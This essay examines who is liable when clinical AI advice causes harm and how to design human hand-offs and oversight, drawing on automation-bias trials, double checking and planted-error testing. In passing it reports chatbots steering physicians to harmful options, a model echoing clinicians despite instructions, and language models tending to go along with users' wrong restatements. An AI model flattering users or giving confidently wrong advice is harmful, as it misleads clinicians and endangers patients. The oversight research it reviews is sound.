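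A good economic argument for this principle is that liability prevents the most harm when it falls on whoever can prevent that harm most easily. A model that misses one kind of bleed may do so in hundreds of hospitals. Its developer can find the pattern and fix the error for all of them, while a radiologist may meet it once in five years. But the doctor at the bedside, unlike the developer, can see that a particular patient has just become confused and started vomiting.

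In an interview with Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that, by his account, would make physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. Glenn Cohen was surprised by how much the federation emphasized physicians, and thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

Still, there are serious reasons to keep professionals liable. A doctor who risks nothing by following wrong advice has less legal reason to check it, and checking is much of why a doctor is there. A patient also knows who the doctor was, whereas proving a defect in a model can take expert witnesses and access to records that the developer controls. A medical board can also discipline a doctor or require an explanation. Nonalgorithmic makes this point against a model state law that would license companies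 to treat patients through AI, sometimes without human supervision of each case. Under that law, a physician named as such a company's medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for the AI's outputs.

The other parties have interests too. The AMA represents the people its proposal would protect. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA not to impose extra monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

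A rule that protects doctors who use an advisory system "as intended" can be read strictly or loosely. Developers typically tell doctors to exercise their own judgement, and software that relies on the FDA's exemption must be intended to let them review its recommendations independently. On a strict reading, a doctor who accepted a wrong recommendation without checking it did not use the software as intended and would get no protection. On a loose reading, any doctor who followed the software's advice would be protected, including one who ignored an obvious mistake. Protecting doctors only when they had no practical way to discover the error would avoid both results, but courts would need evidence of what the doctor saw and how long they had to look at it.

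## Designing a hand-off that leaves someone accountable

A *hand-off* is the point at which advice, information and responsibility pass from a system to a person, or from one person to the next. It should give a named person a real chance to refuse, which takes authority, information, time and skill. It should also create a record at the time, because without one a court cannot learn what a doctor saw or how long the doctor had to look at it.

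### What the person needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these needs into a framework for human oversight. To notice a problem, an overseer must have the relevant information, detect the problem and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the time left, with bearable downsides.

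A hand-off can fail on just one of these points. The physicians whom a chatbot steered towards harmful options had full authority to reject its advice, but few noticed anything wrong, so more authority wouldn't have helped. A Spanish police officer who thinks a risk level is too high has no authority to lower it, and more training wouldn't change that.

Gaube and colleagues also separate the person who handles a single case from the people who look for patterns across many cases or enforce the rules. They applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is a good reason to name one person for each decision. The template is a sensible checklist, but they did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

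In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. Teams tended to build programs that missed more cases than a single agent's program. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. AI agents don't get tired or fear a manager, so this parallel is not evidence about hospital staff.

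### Recording the person's view before the advice appears

If a doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't sway that diagnosis. The hospital can also use that record to see when the advice changed a decision and whether the change was for the better.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the model's analysis before giving their own had similar overall scores to those who gave their own first, but scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That difference favours showing the model's analysis first, but the model did better than unaided clinicians, so anything that drew them closer to its answers tended to raise their scores. The trial therefore can't show which order better protects people from bad advice.

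Going first took clinicians somewhat longer, an average of 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Those who followed the instructions averaged 723 seconds, 92 more than the 631-second average.

When clinicians went first, the model sometimes repeated their ideas, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Designers can easily fix this by saving the clinician's answer where the model can't read it until the model has given its own.

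### Friction that makes people think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupts a quick decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential early test with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to see it or wait 30 seconds for it.

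| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, though people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. But accuracy across all meals barely changed, so participants must have done worse with forcing on the meals the AI got right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient for about 67% of those meals with forcing and 72% without it.

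At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the adviser is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about four points. The gap between 67% and 72% could be chance, so these figures are more an illustration of the trade-off than a measurement of it. Forcing can still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

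Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. A hospital should probably use forcing only for dangerous drugs, since staff who face a delay on every routine dose will learn to wait it out without thinking.

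### Explanations and confidence signals

An explanation is most useful when it makes the advice easier to check than to work out. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. A doctor can check "halve the dose, because this morning's kidney result is low" in a few seconds by looking up the result, but a paragraph about how the model generally handles kidney disease gives the doctor nothing to look up.

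*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%, but the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

Other explanations may reassure people without making their decisions more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading an explanation, yet their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

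Evidence on showing the AI's confidence is mixed too. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing it helped people follow right advice more and wrong advice less. However, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moves towards the AI's. That helps an overconfident person working with a less confident AI, but it could do harm when the AI is confidently wrong, because it removes the doubt that would have made the person check.

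### A traffic light for advice

Qazi and colleagues first measured how much planted errors lowered physicians' scores, then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

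Under the trial's registered plan, three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour of the light. Red means the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means it is higher but short of 100%, and green means it is 100%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain for something that takes a second to read, though the true effect could be very small. Because these physicians saw both cues together, the result doesn't show whether the light or the accuracy figure caused the gain.

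The average also doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. Suppose doctors catch 50% of wrong recommendations without a light, 75% when the light is red or orange, and 20% when it is green. If the light is red or orange for 80 of 100 wrong recommendations, doctors catch 60 of those 80 and 4 of the 20 marked green. The total of 64 is more than the 50 they would catch without a light, but without it they would have caught 10 of the 20 marked green. If the light warns about only half of the wrong recommendations, doctors catch 47 or 48, fewer than with no light. With these numbers, the light has to warn about at least 55% of wrong recommendations to help.

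The trial may have made that easier than it would be in practice. Researchers planted the errors, so the models were rating mistakes that none of them had made. A model presumably rates its own mistakes as plausible, and other models trained on similar text may do the same. One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice. Before a hospital installs such a light, it should measure how often wrong advice from its own system turns the light green.

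### A second reader

If two people each catch 66% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch about 89%. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a 2026 trial with 82 nurses in two children's hospitals, tested this in simulations with planted medication errors. In the independent double checks, each nurse was supposed to check the drug, dose and other details separately.

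| | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The second nurse added about 11 points, half the gain expected if the two checks were statistically independent. Double-checking helped experienced nurses a lot but didn't help less experienced ones. One reason may be *social loafing*, making less effort when someone else shares the task. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

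Hospital wards rarely achieve even this much independence. In *Double checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check. Only 36 doses (1%) were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and these checks did not reduce errors. A nurse who hears "that's five milligrams, isn't it?" can be swayed by it, much as a model can be swayed by reading the doctor's diagnosis.

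Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. The nurses may have asked for a second check when something worried them, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Results are better in some settings. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomised trial in which adverse events fell when pairs of emergency doctors discussed their patients, mainly because there were fewer near misses. A hospital that pays for a second reader should not assume that a second signature means the work was checked again, and should keep the first reader's answer hidden until the second has finished.

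### The right to stop

The power to refuse one recommendation differs from the power to stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, a manager may ignore the AI's score for one applicant, but only a technician or a compliance officer can switch the scoring off. In their air traffic example, controllers can disable a malfunctioning tool themselves. A controller with two aircraft converging can't wait for a technician, as a hiring manager usually can.

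A nurse holding a syringe is closer to the controller. The nurse should be able to withhold a dose immediately, without anyone's permission, and the pharmacist should be able to suspend a whole category of recommendations if the same mistake appears twice. Everyone also needs to know beforehand whose instructions take priority, as pilots do with TCAS.

A patient with sepsis can die while staff stop to discuss an antibiotic, so every stop needs a deadline and a named person who decides what happens next. Staff also need to be able to work without the software, which is harder if they are out of practice. The case for a broad right to stop rests more on argument than on trials, but without that right, a nurse who has correctly spotted a fault may have to watch the system repeat it with the next patient.

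### How people hand patients to each other

Hospitals have long had to manage hand-offs between doctors, because patients still need care when a shift ends. The best-known method is I-PASS. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* explains that each letter stands for one part of the hand-off. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing, and describes what could change and how to respond. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the situation and the plan so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

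In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues report testing a hand-off programme built around I-PASS in nine hospitals. The programme included training, and senior doctors observed the hand-offs. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
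| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Spoken hand-offs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no control group, so other improvements could explain part of the reduction. But unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients hadn't simply become less ill.

Better hand-offs don't always measurably improve patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* compared about 1,000 patients before the intervention with a similar number afterwards and found no significant difference in readmissions, infections or delirium.

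Pilots and surgical teams use a shorter version of the receiver's step, called *read-back*. A controller clears an aircraft to 35,000 feet, the pilot repeats the number, and the controller listens for mistakes. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist may repeat the name and dose of a drug the surgeon asks for, then say when the patient has received it. Read-back catches mishearing but not a wrong order that everyone heard correctly, although saying the order aloud gives others in the room a chance to object.

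Much of this also applies when the sender is a machine. Software can put its advice in a fixed order and include instructions for what to do if the patient gets worse. In the study by Bean and colleagues, about half the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their answer, so the receiver's restatement could be especially useful with chatbots. A program could prompt users to say what they plan to do and why, then point out what they have missed.

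Other parts of a hand-off between doctors don't carry over to an AI system. An outgoing doctor can say "I'm not happy about this one", and the incoming doctor knows how rarely that colleague worries. A language model will also produce an answer if asked what worries it, but the answer may have little to do with what led to the recommendation. A model that tends to go along with its users may also accept a wrong restatement. The outgoing doctor is still answerable after going home, but a program never is, so the hospital needs a named employee to answer for the system's part.

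### One prescription, from system to patient

The following invented case shows what a good record might contain. A patient who weighs 80 kg has a blood clot in the leg. The hospital's system recommends enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, at the standard dose for that weight, 80 mg every 12 hours. Weak kidneys clear the drug slowly, so the usual dose for this weight drops to 80 mg once a day when kidney clearance is below 30 ml a minute. The system used Monday's kidney result, but it is now Wednesday and a new result has just arrived.

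| | System | Doctor (Brandt) | Pharmacist (Iqbal) | Nurse (Moreau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and version | 80 mg every 12 hours; version 4.2, 09:10 | Opened the advice at 09:24 | Opened the doctor's dose and the advice at 10:10 | Opened the corrected order at 10:40 |
| Evidence seen | Weight, scan, Monday's kidney result (55 ml/min) | The same, plus an examination of the leg | Wednesday's kidney result (24 ml/min), all current drugs | Wristband, allergies, syringe label, no bleeding |
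| Own view first | None | 80 mg every 12 hours, saved at 09:22 | 80 mg every 24 hours, saved at 10:09 | No bleeding or allergy, saved at 10:38 |
| Decision and reason | Recommends the drug because of the clot, and sets the dose by weight | Follows the advice, which matches own view | Queries the dose because of the kidneys; Brandt changes the order at 10:20 | Gives 80 mg at 11:00; patient, drug and dose match the order |
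| Who acts next | Brandt | Iqbal | Moreau | Thursday's nurse, at 11:00 |
| What triggers a stop | No weight or kidney result on file | Bleeding or a planned operation | A new kidney result or an interacting drug | Bleeding, a fall, or a reminder that contradicts the order |
| Who checks the outcome | The system's named owner, monthly | Brandt, on Friday: clot, bleeding and blood count | Iqbal, on Thursday: kidney result | Moreau, at the end of the shift: bleeding |

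Brandt wrote down a view first but still missed the problem, because Brandt and the system had both relied on Monday's kidney result. Agreement based on the same outdated result isn't a real check. Iqbal caught the problem by looking at newer evidence.

The system's own stop rule didn't help, because it required a kidney result but not a recent one. Its owner can now change the rule to require a result from the past 24 hours. Without the record, the hospital would see only a correct order and a patient who was fine, and the system would make the same mistake with the next patient whose kidneys were failing.

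If the patient bleeds anyway, the record shows that Brandt was responsible for choosing the drug, Iqbal for checking the dose against the patient's kidney function, and Moreau for making sure the right patient got the right syringe. Nobody can say they assumed somebody else had looked at the kidney result.

The software should save each person's own view before it displays the advice, so that nobody can enter it afterwards. It should also prompt the person for a reason whether they follow the advice or reject it. Polish job centres required a justification only from counsellors who changed a profile, which made agreeing easier.

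### What it costs across 100 cases

The table shows the estimated extra time for 100 such prescriptions if a second nurse checks either all of them or only the 20 most dangerous.

| Step | Minutes per case | Second nurse for all 100 | Second nurse for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor records own view first | 1.53 | 153 | 153 |
| Pharmacist works out the dose separately | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Nurse completes the record | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
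| Second nurse checks the dose | 6.4 | 640 | 128 |
| Staff check and record the outcome | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total minutes | | 1,143 | 631 |

The doctor's time of 92 seconds comes from the trial by Everett and colleagues, and the second nurse's time is the average that Westbrook and colleagues observed. The other three figures are guesses, which a hospital should replace with its own timings. Most of the double checks that Westbrook and colleagues timed were not independent, so an independent one could take longer.

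Checking everything twice takes about 19 hours per 100 prescriptions, and the selective version takes about 10.5 hours. That is still more than six minutes per prescription, longer than the average profiling interview at a Polish job centre. Doing every step for only the 20 most dangerous prescriptions would take just under four hours.

If a hospital can't give staff enough time to review every case, letting low-risk advice take effect automatically is better than asking them to approve it faster. The hospital can audit a sample and say openly that nobody reviews each of these cases. Staff then have time for the cases where a mistake could kill someone, and nobody takes the blame for a review they had no time to do.

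### Testing the hand-off with planted errors

Adherence figures can't show whether a hand-off works, because nobody knows how much of the advice was wrong. A tester can solve this by planting a known number of errors. Suppose a hospital runs 200 invented prescriptions through the chain, 100 of them with a planted error. The doctor catches 50 errors, the pharmacist catches 25 of the remaining 50, and the nurse catches 5 of the last 25. The nurse's check looks weak, but it reduces the number of errors that would have reached patients from 25 to 20.

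How staff handle the 100 correct prescriptions matters just as much as whether they catch the planted errors. A pharmacist who queries everything will catch every planted error but will delay treatment for every patient. The test should therefore report how often staff rejected correct advice as well as how often they caught wrong advice.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often staff catch errors. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%.

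The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, including outdated facts, as in the enoxaparin case, and missing warnings. Errors should also be rare in at least part of the test. In the nudge trial, half the recommendations were wrong, and people who expect frequent errors probably check more carefully than people who see one a month.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* shows how much a simulated drug administration with planted hazards can reveal. The typical hospital staff member who took part found or avoided six of the eight hazards. But only 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, and the same share noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form. The typical participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check.

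People may behave better in a training room than on a busy ward, so a simulation can be run on the ward itself with on-duty staff. *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration* did this with nurses and midwives, who prepared and gave a simulated infusion. They faced the usual interruptions, but no patient could get the wrong drug.

Planting errors in the care of real patients is much harder to justify. If the staff miss the error, the test endangers a patient who gains nothing from taking part. A hospital could instead put fictitious patients in the live queue and block the pharmacy from releasing any drug for them. Even that takes staff time from real patients, so the tests should be few and should stop when the ward is overstretched.

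Planted tests also affect the interests of staff, who could agree in advance to be tested at unannounced times. *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* used a similar arrangement, in which a pharmacist observed nurses giving drugs to real patients. The nurses knew that someone was evaluating the process, gave written consent and could refuse, but they were not told the exact purpose. Managers should use the test results to fix the hand-off and not to discipline individuals, or staff will start querying every prescription to protect themselves.

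Observing real care without planting anything avoids most of these problems, but an observer who sees a dangerous mistake has to intervene. It also takes far longer. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a hospital has to follow about 5,000 prescriptions to see 100 errors, and someone has to establish the right answer in each case.
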